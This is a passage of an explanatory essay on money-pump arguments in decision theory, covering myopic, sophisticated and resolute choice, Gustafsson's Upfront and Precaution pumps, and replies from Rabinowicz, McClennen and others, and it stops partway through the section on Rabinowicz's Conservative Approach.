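# Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice in money-pump arguments

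## How a money pump works and how foresight stops the simplest one

A money-pump argument in decision theory aims to show that certain preferences are irrational. It describes a series of trades in which an agent with those preferences ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. The usual target is a cycle of strict preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Critics tend to reply that only a short-sighted agent would lose money this way, and that an agent who looks ahead, or who makes a plan and keeps to it, would avoid the loss.

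The first published example, in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), is about university jobs. A Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because in each case the prestige outweighs a small difference in pay. But he prefers assistant to full, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the prestige. The department head sells him the associate professorship in place of the assistant one, then the full professorship for a further $25, and then suggests that he would rather be an assistant professor. A footnote credits Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation with inspiring the example.

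As the philosopher Johan Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), it is doubtful that the three philosophers meant this as a money-pump argument in the later sense. Their main complaint against Mr. S. is that he cannot choose rationally among the three jobs, because whichever he takes, he prefers another. The department head comes in afterwards, and the story ends before the last payment. Gustafsson traces the name "money pump" to a 1965 chapter by Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Lawrence Phillips. He aims to defend expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, with a money pump for each of its axioms.

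### Preferences, gaps and the four axioms

Suppose a shopper is choosing fruit, and write X ≿ Y when the shopper ranks X at least as high as Y. The shopper strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) when X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not, as with a ripe apple and a bruised one. The shopper is indifferent between X and Y (X ∼ Y) when both hold, as with two apples from the same crate. There is a preferential gap between X and Y (X ∥ Y) when neither holds, as may happen with an apple and an orange if the shopper cannot compare them.

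A gap and indifference look much the same from outside, since the shopper favours neither side, but a small surcharge distinguishes them. If one of two matching apples goes up by a cent, the shopper takes the other, whereas a shopper stuck between an apple and an orange may stay just as stuck when the apple goes up by a cent. Gustafsson calls the dearer apple a souring, which is a version of an option that is surely worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. A⁻ stands for A minus a small payment, though any other respect the agent cares about would serve as well as money. Gustafsson stipulates that gaps resist souring, so a supposed gap that any souring would break counts as indifference.

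A decision tree sets out choices in the order they come up. Suppose the shopper can buy an apple now or walk on to a second stall, which sells oranges and charges a dollar more for the same apples. The tree has two choice nodes. At the first, the shopper can buy the apple or walk on. At the second, the shopper can buy an orange or the more expensive apple, but can no longer buy the cheaper one.

Expected utility theory applies to prospects, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. According to the theory, there is a function *u* that assigns a number to each outcome, such that X ≿ Y exactly when

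Σ *u*(*o*) · *p*ₓ(*o*) ≥ Σ *u*(*o*) · *p*ᵧ(*o*),

where *p*ₓ(*o*) and *p*ᵧ(*o*) are the probabilities of outcome *o* under X and Y. For prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, four axioms entail this:

- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then the agent strictly prefers a lottery between X and Z to the same lottery with Y in place of X.
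- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then the agent strictly prefers some lottery between X and Z to Y, and strictly prefers Y to some other such lottery.

A preferential gap violates Completeness. Many people doubt this axiom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, they hold that a rational agent may find two options incomparable, often because the options involve values that are hard to trade off. A cycle violates Transitivity because A ≻ B ≻ C should give A ≿ C, which C ≻ A rules out. According to Gustafsson, there are compelling pumps for the first three axioms, but for Continuity there is only something that is almost a pump.

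### Three trades and a dollar

Cyclic preferences can arise in fairly ordinary ways. In Gustafsson's example, a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in both cases prefers less sugar. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because it is sweeter. If A, B and C are one, two and three lumps, the drinker's preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

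In *Money Pump with Foresight*, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz also describes someone who compares options in several respects and prefers the one that most respects favour. His example has a hundred options and a hundred respects. Ninety-nine respects favour the second option over the first, ninety-nine favour the third over the second, and so on up to the hundredth, yet ninety-nine favour the first over the hundredth.

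Suppose an agent has the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and starts with A. A trader makes up to three offers and stops if the agent refuses one.

| Node | What the agent keeps by declining | What the agent gets by accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C, or the next offer |
| 2 | C | B, or the next offer |
| 3 | B | A⁻, that is, A minus $1 |

The fee has to be small enough that A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B. An agent who strictly prefers A to B presumably does so by some margin, and the trader can set the fee below that margin. If a dollar is too much, a cent may be small enough. If an amount that small makes no difference to the agent's preferences, the trader can ask for a small chance of a larger payment. This makes the exploitation probabilistic but costs the trader nothing.

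Myopic choice means treating each choice as if it were the only one the agent will make. A myopic agent that starts with A trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A⁻, because it prefers each new option to the one it holds. It now has what it started with, less a dollar, and it could have kept the dollar by declining the first offer. (In Rabinowicz's version the agent pays a fee at every trade, so it loses three fees, but the mechanism is the same.) Each choice looks right on its own, but the series serves the agent badly, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) characterizes a dynamic choice problem.

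Looking at the whole tree instead of taking the offers one by one is not enough. A naive agent does this, but it picks the plan that looks best without asking whether it will later depart from it. The available plans end in A, A⁻, B or C, and the first difficulty is saying which of these looks best to an agent with cyclic preferences. The ordinary rule is to choose an option only if one prefers no other available option to it. This rules out all four, because the agent prefers C to A, B to C, A to B, and A to A⁻.

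Gustafsson therefore tries a weaker rule from the literature on voting and choice. It excludes an option X only if some available Y beats X and everything that X beats. If, as is plausible, the agent prefers C to A⁻, the rule excludes A⁻, because A beats both A⁻ and B, the only option that A⁻ beats. The rule leaves A, B and C.

So the naive agent may choose the plan of accepting twice and then declining, which ends in B. At node 3, after accepting twice, it can no longer get A. It prefers A⁻ to B, the two remaining options, so it pays the dollar. The rule permits this loss but does not force it, since a naive agent that chose the plan of keeping A would have avoided it. Still, an agent can consider every plan in the tree and lose in the same way as one that considers none.

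### Looking ahead

Someone with faultless preferences can still lose money to a better-informed trader, for example by paying too much for a car with a hidden fault. If an agent accepts C for A without knowing that two more offers are coming, its loss may likewise be due to ignorance rather than to the structure of its preferences. Rabinowicz concludes that a convincing argument must assume an agent who knows at least as much as the would-be exploiter, including any plan the exploiter is acting on. Gustafsson builds the same condition into the definition of a money-pump argument, requiring the agent to know the whole set-up in advance. Gustafsson also holds the agent's preferences constant throughout, because an agent who has to give up its cyclic preferences to escape the pump has not vindicated them.

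An agent that knows the set-up, however, has no reason to choose as if it did not. Rabinowicz quotes the philosopher Frederic Schick, who wrote in 1986 that the agent "need not act as if he wore blinders."

Sophisticated choice is one precise way to avoid myopia. The agent predicts its own later choices by backward induction, starting at the end of the decision tree, and uses those predictions to choose now.

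At node 3 the choice is between A⁻ and B. The agent prefers A⁻, so it predicts that it would accept. At node 2, accepting B therefore leads to A⁻, while declining means keeping C. The agent prefers C to A⁻, so it would decline. At node 1, accepting therefore leads to C, while declining means keeping A. The agent prefers C to A, so it accepts the first offer, declines the second, and ends up with C without having paid anything.

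Oddly, the agent escapes the pump by stopping at C, even though it prefers B and could trade C for B at no cost. It declines B only because it expects that it would then keep trading.

The calculation at node 2 assumes that the agent prefers C to A⁻. This has to be a separate premise, because inferring C ≻ A⁻ from C ≻ A ≻ A⁻ requires Transitivity, which this agent violates. Rabinowicz works out what happens if the agent instead prefers A⁻ to C. It would then accept at node 2 as well as at node 3, so accepting at node 1 would lead to A⁻. Because it prefers A to A⁻, it declines the first offer and keeps A. The agent therefore avoids the loss whichever of C and A⁻ it prefers, and that preference affects only where it stops.

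The result also holds for longer cycles and more rounds of offers, provided that a single refusal ends the trading. In Rabinowicz's proof, a sophisticated agent correctly predicts where accepting the first offer will lead, so it accepts only if it prefers that outcome to what it already has. It also never completes a full cycle, because it would then end up with an option it could have had for less money at an earlier node, and it would have stopped there.

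A well-known objection to backward induction is that it requires the agent to trust that it will choose rationally later, and this trust is hard to defend at a node the agent could reach only by having already chosen irrationally. The objection does not apply to the three-trade tree, because only node 3 lies off the path that backward induction prescribes, and at node 3 there are no later choices to predict.

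The simplest pump is therefore a weak argument against cyclic preferences. An agent that doesn't know which offers are coming may lose only because it lacks information. If it knows and still loses, the fault may lie in its habit of considering offers one at a time, since an agent with the same cyclic preferences that plans ahead loses nothing to the same trader. Even Edward McClennen, a leading critic of backward induction, accepted in 1990 that sophisticated agents avoid this pump.

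The sophisticated agent reasons from the prediction that it would take A⁻ at node 3, even though it once had A without paying. That prediction relies on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice node depends only on what the agent can still reach from that node. Resolute choice means following an adopted plan even where one would have chosen otherwise without it. In the three-trade tree, a resolute agent could plan to trade as far as B and then decline A⁻ at node 3, despite preferring A⁻ to B.

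The dispute over money pumps depends on these two ideas. Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that looking ahead leads the agent to pay, and the argument relies on Decision-Tree Separability throughout. If an agent could rationally follow an earlier plan against its preference at a later node, it could avoid those trades too.

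## Gustafsson's case that foresight does not protect the agent

In the three-trade pump, a sophisticated agent can stop at C because a single refusal ends the trading. A more persistent trader could remove that option. In 1997 Rabinowicz, who had earlier argued that foresight stops money pumps, found a version in which the trader repeats any offer the agent refuses.

### A trader who repeats the offer

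The agent again starts with A, and its preferences are A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. Over three rounds, the trader offers C for A, then B for C, then A⁻ for B. If the agent refuses an offer, the trader repeats it in the next round.

In the last round the agent accepts the offer, because it prefers what is offered to what it has and no more offers will follow. Working backwards, it finds that it would also accept in the second round. So if it refuses the first offer, it will trade twice and end up with B. If it accepts, it will trade three times and end up with A⁻. It prefers A⁻ to B, so it accepts all three offers and loses the dollar. Accepting always leaves the agent one step further round the cycle than refusing would, and it prefers each option in the cycle to the one before. Rabinowicz proves the same result for any number of options and rounds.

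The objection about trusting oneself after an irrational choice, which the three-trade tree avoids, applies here because the calculation relies on what the agent would do after refusing the first offer. Gustafsson shows how this can make the pump fail. Suppose the agent expects that if it accepted the first offer, it would foolishly refuse the next two and be left with C, but that if it refused the first offer, it would trade up to B. It should then refuse, because it prefers B to C. Accepting would be irrational, and the foolish refusals would come only after that mistake. The agent's expectations are therefore compatible with its choosing rationally as long as it has not yet made a mistake, and it pays nothing.

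### Paying at the start

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem by changing the order of the offers. In their Upfront Money Pump, the trader first offers to go away if the agent pays a dollar, and the trading ends as soon as the agent accepts any offer.

| Node | If the agent accepts | If the agent declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ | the next offer |
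| 2 | B | the next offer |
| 3 | C | A |

An agent that declines all three offers keeps A for free. But at node 3 the agent prefers C to A, so it would accept C. Declining at node 2 would therefore lead to C, and the agent prefers B to C, so it would accept B. Declining at node 1 would therefore lead to B, and the agent prefers A⁻ to B, so it pays the dollar.

This decision problem is BI-terminating, which means that every choice backward induction prescribes ends the problem. Here it prescribes accepting at once, so the agent would reach the later nodes only by departing from the prescription. This allows a proof with a weaker assumption about trust. The proof assumes only that the agent is rational at nodes it can reach without an irrational choice, and that at those nodes it trusts itself to be rational at other such nodes.

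The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent can reach all three nodes without choosing irrationally. At node 3 it would take C. At node 2 it would predict this, and since it prefers B to C, declining there would be irrational. But the agent can reach node 3 only by declining at node 2, so the supposition is false. At least one of the refusals, at node 1 or node 2, must be irrational.

Suppose next that the agent can reach node 2 without choosing irrationally. Then declining at node 1 is not irrational, so declining at node 2 must be irrational, and the agent would take B there. The agent would predict this at node 1. Since it prefers A⁻ to B, declining at node 1 would be irrational, which contradicts the supposition. So declining at node 1 is irrational, and the agent has to pay.

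One possible objection is that paying might be irrational too, leaving the agent no rational move at node 1. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that the agent may well expect to take B if it declines, and that paying is obviously rational given that expectation. They add that the proof doesn't carry over to the repeated offers, because accepting the first of those leads to further choices. To show that those choices end in A⁻, one would again have to assume that the agent chooses rationally after a move that might be irrational.

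The loss can be large. If the agent would pay one more cent for each step round the cycle, however much it was already paying, then in a longer tree of the same kind it pays just over a million dollars to keep A. Some philosophers still treat foresight as a sufficient defence. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, restates the argument in monosyllables and remarks in a note that the point "has not quite caught on yet."

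Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, use another BI-terminating tree against agents who care whether the odds of a bet are known. They assume rational choice only at nodes the agent can reach without choosing irrationally, whereas standard backward induction assumes it at every node.

A myopic agent escapes the Upfront pump. It declines A⁻ and then B, because it prefers A to each of them, and then takes C without having paid anything. A naive agent also escapes if it uses the rule that excludes A⁻ from the outcomes worth planning for. A defender of cyclic preferences could therefore answer each pump by pointing to a different way of choosing that avoids it. Gustafsson's "A Universal Money Pump for the Myopic, Naive, and Minimally Sophisticated" (*Mind*, April 2025) aims to block this reply with a single pump for agents that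 choose myopically, naively or with a minimum of foresight.

### Two ways to resist paying

One reply to the Upfront pump is that the agent never really had the option of keeping A. To keep it, the agent would have to decline C at node 3, and at node 1 it cannot make its later self do so. Paying the dollar gets it the best outcome it can secure.

Gustafsson agrees that the choice at node 1 is rational given the agent's preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because their cyclic structure prevents the agent from keeping A. This seems right, since if the agent preferred A to C and its other preferences were unchanged, it would decline every offer in the same tree and keep A.

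Another reply gives the agent a different rule for choosing, called self-regulation. In his notes, Gustafsson traces the rule to a 2017 article by the philosopher Arif Ahmed and mentions a similar idea in earlier work by Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden. Where it can, a self-regulating agent avoids any move that might rationally lead to an outcome it would not be willing to choose if it could pick directly from all the outcomes in the tree. Given a choice among A, A⁻, B and C, the agent would not pick A⁻, so it declines at node 1 and keeps its dollar.

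Gustafsson objects that the proof by contradiction still applies to such an agent. At node 1 it is in effect choosing between A⁻ and B, and it prefers A⁻. Ahmed answers first that even if self-regulating agents are irrational, they avoid exploitation. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant, because the question is whether cyclic preferences are irrational. Ahmed's second answer is that an agent should judge its present options by what it would choose from the whole tree, even when it holds its later choices fixed. Gustafsson replies that this more or less restates self-regulation, and so assumes the point at issue. But the proof also relies on a disputed assumption, namely that a preference for A⁻ over B settles a choice in which only those two outcomes are in prospect.

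Gustafsson therefore offers a pump that self-regulation does not block. Suppose the agent holds a gamble that yields A, B or C, each with probability 1/3. A⁻⁻ is A minus two small payments, which together are too small to reverse any preference in the cycle. The trader offers to take one payment now and leave. If the agent declines, the trader waits for the result of the gamble and then offers C⁻⁻ for A, A⁻⁻ for B, or B⁻⁻ for C.

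The agent would accept any of these later trades. Declining now therefore gives it equal chances of A⁻⁻, B⁻⁻ and C⁻⁻, while paying now gives it equal chances of A⁻, B⁻ and C⁻. It prefers to pay once. Self-regulation doesn't help, because the agent prefers its original gamble to both prospects, so either choice leads to something it would not have picked from the whole tree. The argument needs one extra, fairly modest principle, that one gamble is better than another if their equally likely outcomes can be paired so that each outcome of the first is better by a small payment.

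### From the loss to the preferences

Even if an agent with cyclic preferences has to pay, it takes a further argument to show that its preferences are irrational. Gustafsson relies on two principles:

- The Principle of Unexploitability: an agent that knows its decision problem, and could keep X by walking away from all of an exploiter's offers, does not follow a plan that gives it X⁻ instead.
- The Principle of Preferential Invulnerability: if some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to violate a requirement of rationality, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

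The first principle implies that something has gone wrong when the agent pays to keep A. The second implies that the preferences that forced it to pay are irrational even if the agent never meets such a trader. Gustafsson thinks there is no such thing as rational luck, so whether someone is rational can't depend on whom they happen to meet.

Rabinowicz accepts that cyclic preferences are exploitable but doubts that this makes them irrational, because preferences and beliefs can have good grounds even when they have bad consequences. Suppose someone expects to be brainwashed into being too sceptical of some hypothesis. On the supposition that they will give it a probability of 1/2 tomorrow, they give it 3/4 today, which is reasonable because it is sensible to distrust one's brainwashed self. A bookmaker can sell them a bet on the hypothesis today for 15, refundable if tomorrow's probability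 turns out not to be 1/2, and buy it back tomorrow for 10. With a suitable side bet, the customer loses 1 whatever happens. If the bookmaker also adds a small bonus to each bet and is sure to make tomorrow's offer regardless, even a customer who looks ahead will take all the bets.

Rabinowicz himself sees a weakness in this analogy, which is that an agent with cyclic preferences does not expect them to get worse, since they stay the same throughout. So he adds a comparison with a married couple who share their money but make decisions separately. If the wife prefers B to A and A to C, and the husband prefers C to B, a trader can take them round the cycle for a fee at each step. The couple loses money although neither spouse is irrational. Rabinowicz thinks a single person's decisions at different times can be like this. In his view, whether each decision is rational depends on the person's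 beliefs and values at that time, and it is desirable for the decisions to be coordinated, but rationality does not require it.

Brian Hedden makes a similar comparison, pointing out that rational players in a Prisoner's Dilemma also end up worse off than they could have been. Gustafsson replies that those players want different things, whereas an agent in a money pump has the same preferences at every node and knows what it has already done. One would expect such an agent to have no trouble coordinating with itself. The same difference counts against the example of the couple, because the trader exploits their disagreement.

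This weakens the analogy but does not establish the Principle of Unexploitability. Someone who thinks rationality applies only to individual decisions can accept every step of the Upfront pump and still deny that the loss reveals a fault. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave this question open in their joint paper.

### Preferential gaps

An agent with a preferential gap is harder to exploit, because it has no preference between the two options that a trader could use. Gustafsson has nonetheless argued that gaps make an agent exploitable, first in the book and then, as Elga and Gustafsson note, in "A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness", an article for *Theory and Decision*. The book's argument starts with a pump that doesn't quite work.

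In this Single-Souring Money Pump the agent has A, prefers A to A⁻, and has a gap between B and each of them. At node 1 it can keep A or swap it for B. If it swaps, then at node 2 it can keep B or swap it for A⁻. An agent that makes both swaps has paid for something it could have kept for free. But because of the gap, neither choice at node 2 is irrational. If the agent keeps B, the trader has exchanged B for A and gained no money. So the pump is not forcing, because rationality permits the steps towards the loss but doesn't require them.

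Gustafsson next asks where an agent that makes both swaps goes wrong, on the assumption that its beliefs and preferences are in order. He argues as follows:

1. Making both swaps is irrational, because the agent knowingly ends up with A⁻ when it could have had A.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, at least one of the choices in it is irrational.
3. The swap at node 2 is not irrational. The agent can no longer get A, and by Decision-Tree Separability only the options it can still reach matter. So the swap at node 1 must be the irrational one.
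4. Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact do later. So the swap at node 1 is irrational even if the agent would go on to keep B.

The resulting rule is Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Suppose an agent can either take X or move on to a choice between Y and X⁻, a souring of X that it likes less than X. If the agent knows the decision problem and does not prefer Y to X⁻, the rule requires it to take X.

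An agent that follows this rule keeps A in the Single-Souring pump and loses nothing, but the rule makes it vulnerable to the Precaution Money Pump. Suppose that the agent's gap between A and B persists after small payments on either side. It then has a gap between B and each of A, A⁻ and A⁻⁻, and another between A and B⁻. Gustafsson assumes that a gap that persists after small payments on one side must also persist after small payments on the other. The agent starts with A, and trading again ends once it accepts an offer.

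| Node | If the agent accepts | If the agent declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ | the next offer |
| 2 | A⁻⁻ | the next offer |
| 3 | B | the next offer |
| 4 | B⁻ | A |

At node 4 the agent might choose either A or B⁻, because there is a gap between them. At node 3 it can take B or move on to node 4. It doesn't prefer A to B⁻, so precaution requires it to take B. At node 2 it is therefore choosing between A⁻⁻ and B, and it might choose either because there is a gap between them too. At node 1 it can take A⁻ or move on to what is in effect a choice between A⁻⁻ and B. It doesn't prefer B to A⁻⁻, so precaution requires it to take A⁻. The agent therefore pays for A, which it could have kept by declining four times.

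This pump is not BI-terminating, because the agent may rationally decline at node 2 and then face another choice. But Gustafsson gives a proof that doesn't depend on how the agent would behave after a mistake. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the agent can rationally decline at node 1 and so reach node 2. If it could reach all four nodes without choosing irrationally, declining at node 3 would violate precaution, so it could not have reached node 4 that way. If it could reach nodes 2 and 3 but not node 4, it would take B at node 3, and declining at node 1 would violate precaution. If it could reach node 2 but not node 3, it would take A⁻⁻ at node 2, but at node 1 it would prefer A⁻. Each case leads to a contradiction, so declining at node 1 is irrational.

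A natural objection is that the agent can decline every offer and keep A at node 4, or take B at node 3, without going against any of its preferences. This objection is stronger here than against the Upfront pump, where an agent that wanted to keep A would have to turn down C despite preferring it. The Precaution pump also depends heavily on the rule at node 3. If the agent could rationally decline there, declining at node 1 might lead it to A, which it prefers to A⁻, and nothing would require it to pay.

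Gustafsson considers a stronger version of the objection, in which the agent is certain that it will follow some tie-breaking rule at the later node and so sees no need for precaution. He replies that none of the four steps behind Minimal Unidimensional Precaution depends on how confident the agent is. This is hard to accept when the agent is sure it would keep A, since it would then be giving something up to avoid a loss it knows it would not suffer. Gustafsson grants that the argument would fail if violating the tie-breaking rule were irrational. But whether the agent may take B⁻ at node 4 would then depend on more than the options it can still reach, which Decision-Tree Separability rules out.

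## Resolute choice: escaping the pump by keeping to a plan

In the Upfront pump, the agent pays at node 1 because it expects to take C at node 3. If it could count on itself to refuse C there, it could decline all three offers and keep both A and its dollar. Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that rational agents can sometimes count on themselves in this way.

### Cooperation between earlier and later selves

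McClennen treats an agent who chooses at several times as something like a group of people, one for each time. A sophisticated agent regards its later selves as independent players whose moves it can only predict. In a passage quoted in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013), McClennen thinks the agent can do better by reaching "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". The arrangement has to be good for both the self who makes the plan and the self who carries it out, so that the later self has its own reason to follow the plan.

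Jaffray illustrates the problem with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent dislikes unknown odds, so it would rather bet on red than on black or yellow, even if the other bet comes with a small bonus. Someone will toss a fair coin and draw a ball. With round sums in place of Jaffray's symbols, the agent has these options:

- Before the toss, it can take a bet that pays $1 for certain, plus $100 if the result is heads and black or tails and yellow. The chance of the $100 is exactly one in three, whatever the mix of black and yellow.
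- If it waits for the toss, it can bet on red for $100. Or it can take $2 for certain, plus $100 if the ball is black (after heads) or yellow (after tails).

Waiting and then taking the $2 bet pays a dollar more than the early bet, whatever happens. But once the coin has landed, the odds on black or yellow are unknown and the agent would rather bet on red. A sophisticated agent foresees that if it waits, it will bet on red, which gives a one-in-three chance of $100 without the extra dollar. It therefore takes the early bet and always ends up a dollar worse off than if it had waited and taken the $2 bet. A resolute agent waits and then takes the $2 bet, although by then it would rather bet on red.

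Resolute choice violates Decision-Tree Separability. Suppose the bonus bet after tails were on black instead of yellow, and the early bet paid nothing. For Jaffray's agent, the best plan, judged from the start, would then be to bet on red both times. So a resolute agent bets on black after heads in the original tree and on red after heads in the altered one, even though its options after heads are the same in both.

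Jaffray considers explaining why an agent's selves would cooperate a fundamental problem for resolute choice, since game theory recommends sophisticated choice to players who don't cooperate. The suggested answer is that the selves share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another.

In the Upfront pump, a resolute agent can plan to decline every offer. Turning down A⁻ at node 1 and B at node 2 fits its preferences, because it prefers A to both and expects to end up with A. At node 3 it has to turn down C, even though it prefers C to A. If it does, it ends up with A and has paid nothing.

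All of the agent's selves prefer A to A⁻, so McClennen's argument gives them a reason to cooperate in avoiding A⁻. It gives them no particular reason to settle on A, because their preferences stay the same throughout and they all prefer C to A. The plan of declining twice and then taking C was also available from the start. Because the preferences are cyclic, whichever of A, B and C the agent plans for, all of its selves would rather have one of the others. In the urn case, by contrast, the agent initially prefers the waiting plan to every alternative, and only its later self disagrees.

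Jaffray also describes a much weaker kind of cooperation, in which each self rules out only the moves that appear solely in dominated plans. A plan is dominated if another plan never yields less and sometimes yields more. This is enough to stop money pumps, although Jaffray shows that the agent can still end up with a dominated plan in other problems. In the Upfront pump, this rule would exclude A⁻ at node 1, and an agent that looked ahead from there would take B at node 2. Like the self-regulating agent, it keeps its dollar by passing up A⁻ for B, which it likes less.

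### Acting against a preference

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice sounds plausible only until someone spells out how it works. He finds six versions in the literature and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments.

Gustafsson cites David Gauthier and Lara Buchak for the Counter-Preferential Approach, on which an agent that has adopted a plan follows it even while preferring not to. He objects that this is irrational. The descriptions of the outcomes are supposed to include everything the agent cares about, so if it prefers C to A at node 3, it has already taken into account any reason to choose A.

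Gauthier's defence is that the plan serves the agent's ends. Following it leads to A, whereas without it the agent would have ended up with A⁻. Gustafsson grants that this may be a good reason to adopt the plan at node 1. At node 3, however, the alternative to A is C, which the agent prefers to A, so following the plan no longer serves the agent's ends.

A resolute chooser can answer that one should judge a plan as a whole, and that the plan to keep A does better than having no plan. This is fairly persuasive in the urn case, where abandoning the plan ruins the agent's best strategy. It is much less persuasive at node 3, because an agent that took C there would also have paid nothing and would have something it preferred to A all along.

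### Changing the preferences or the options

McClennen's writings from 1985 and 1990 suggest the Revision Approach, on which adopting a plan changes what the agent prefers. Once the agent has planned to decline every offer, it prefers A to A⁻, B and C, so nothing at node 3 tempts it. Gustafsson replies that such an escape doesn't vindicate the original preferences, since "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." He takes the same view of experiments in which people don't let themselves be pumped repeatedly. If they escape by revising their preferences, they seem to have learned the argument's intended lesson.

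The best reply is probably that the revision can be local: an agent might come to prefer A to C for this one plan and return to its cyclic preferences afterwards. Gustafsson's second objection covers this case. If declining the first offer with a change of preferences differs from declining it without one, the decision tree should show both options. The original tree leaves out declining with a change. One can add that option with a penalty large enough to make it a bad choice, which leaves the agent facing the original pump. By the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, one such situation is enough, even if it seems rigged, so it doesn't help that revision might carry no penalty elsewhere.

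Revision can seem less objectionable for preferential gaps, since people often form a view about two options only when they have to choose between them. Gustafsson answers that not having formed a view yet isn't a gap, because he understands a preference as a disposition to rank options in a certain way if one were to compare them. So someone who hasn't yet compared two jobs may well have a preference between them. They have a gap only if they still wouldn't rank the jobs after comparing them.

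The Constraint Approach, which Gustafsson traces to Robert Strotz and Peter Hammond, holds that adopting a plan leaves the agent unable to depart from it. He finds this an implausible account of ability, because people who will in fact keep to a plan can usually still do something else. If the agent can bind itself, doing so is again an extra option at node 1. Odysseus, for example, had two different options, sailing past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied. As with revision, one can add to the decision tree an option of binding oneself at a prohibitive cost.

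Defenders of resolute choice need not rely on binding, though. Andreou (2022), in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, suggests that paying to penalize or remove one's alternatives may be a needlessly roundabout way to get the benefits of self-control. If an agent can be resolute while its alternatives stay open, it can keep to its plan even when binding is expensive. But defenders must still explain why it would be rational for the agent to turn down C.

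### Outcomes that record the past

McClennen later suggested that a resolute agent has a second-order preference for steadfastness, which leaves its ordinary preferences unchanged but outweighs them when it is time to act. In the three-trade pump, such an agent could prefer A⁻ to B and still refuse A⁻ at node 3 because it could have had A. Gustafsson objects to this Second-Order Approach, arguing that the axioms of expected utility theory apply to an agent's overall preferences. These should already include any concern for steadfastness, so a separate second-order preference would be redundant.

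The natural way to meet this objection is to include in each outcome whether the agent kept to its plan. On the Fine-Grained Approach, which Gustafsson finds in work by Mark Machina and later McClennen, the options at node 3 of the Upfront pump are "A, having kept to the plan" and "C, having abandoned it". An agent may prefer the first even though it prefers C to A when no plan is involved. It then takes A without going against any preference. The pump may also no longer be possible, because outcomes that include information about the rest of the tree can occur only in some trees.

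Machina defends this kind of preference with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply pick one. Once the coin favours Abigail, she prefers to give Abigail the treat, which seems rational even though she was indifferent between the children before the toss. Gustafsson agrees that her preference is rational but thinks she has it because she cares about fairness. Abigail getting the treat fairly and Abigail getting it unfairly are different outcomes for her, and her choice depends on how these outcomes compare, not on branches of the tree that are closed.

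If any difference could make two outcomes distinct, one could explain away every apparent cycle by describing the outcomes more finely, and the ban on cycles would rule out nothing. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. So the approach works only if it can be rational to care about having kept to a plan, or about having missed a chance to keep A for free.

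Gustafsson thinks it can't be rational to keep to the plan at node 3, because the reasons for adopting it no longer apply and having decided to do something is not in itself a reason to do it. The agent can't appeal to its earlier wishes either, since, leaving the plan aside, it already preferred at node 1 that it would choose C over A. In *Resolution and Resolve*, Bruxvoort (2023) gives past decisions more weight. She distinguishes intentions that people may revise on a whim from resolutions, which they can't rationally drop so easily. But this is an account of resisting temptation, and an agent that prefers C to A throughout isn't being tempted away from anything it preferred.

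Gustafsson uses a sunk-cost argument against a preference for not being pumped. At node 3 of the three-trade pump, the agent can choose A⁻ or B but can no longer get A. Refusing A⁻ because one could once have had A is like sitting through a dull film because the ticket was expensive. Gustafsson adds that this doesn't make it rational to be pumped. Paying for something is irrational when one can still keep it for free, but not necessarily once that option is gone.

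In the Upfront pump the agent pays at the first node, before any cost is sunk, so the argument needs another step. Gustafsson points out that once the agent has declined A⁻, it can't be pumped any more, so a dislike of being pumped wouldn't change its choices at the later nodes. At node 1 it can predict that it won't end up with A, so it should regard A as already lost and choose between A⁻ and B.

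Resolute choosers will reject this argument because it relies on the principle they deny. Calling the loss of A a sunk cost at node 3 of the three-trade pump assumes that only the options still open there matter, which is Decision-Tree Separability. The principle's role is easier to miss in the Upfront pump, because A can still be reached from node 1 and separability allows the agent to consider it there. A is ruled out only by the prediction that the agent would take C at node 3, and this prediction assumes that an earlier plan to refuse C makes no difference to the choice there.

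The comparison with ordinary sunk costs gives separability some independent support, since most people would agree that the filmgoer should leave. However, the filmgoer who stays gets only a dull evening, whereas an agent that lets its plan count in the Upfront pump saves a dollar. So one can accept the usual advice about sunk costs and still doubt that it extends to plans that benefit the agent. (Gustafsson notes that Robert Nozick denied that one should always ignore sunk costs, but sides with Nozick's critics.)

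### Keeping to a plan unless one prefers to depart from it

In 1995, Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed a more modest rule, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach. Under this rule, an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to do otherwise. The agent never acts against a preference, so the objection to the Counter-Preferential Approach doesn't apply.

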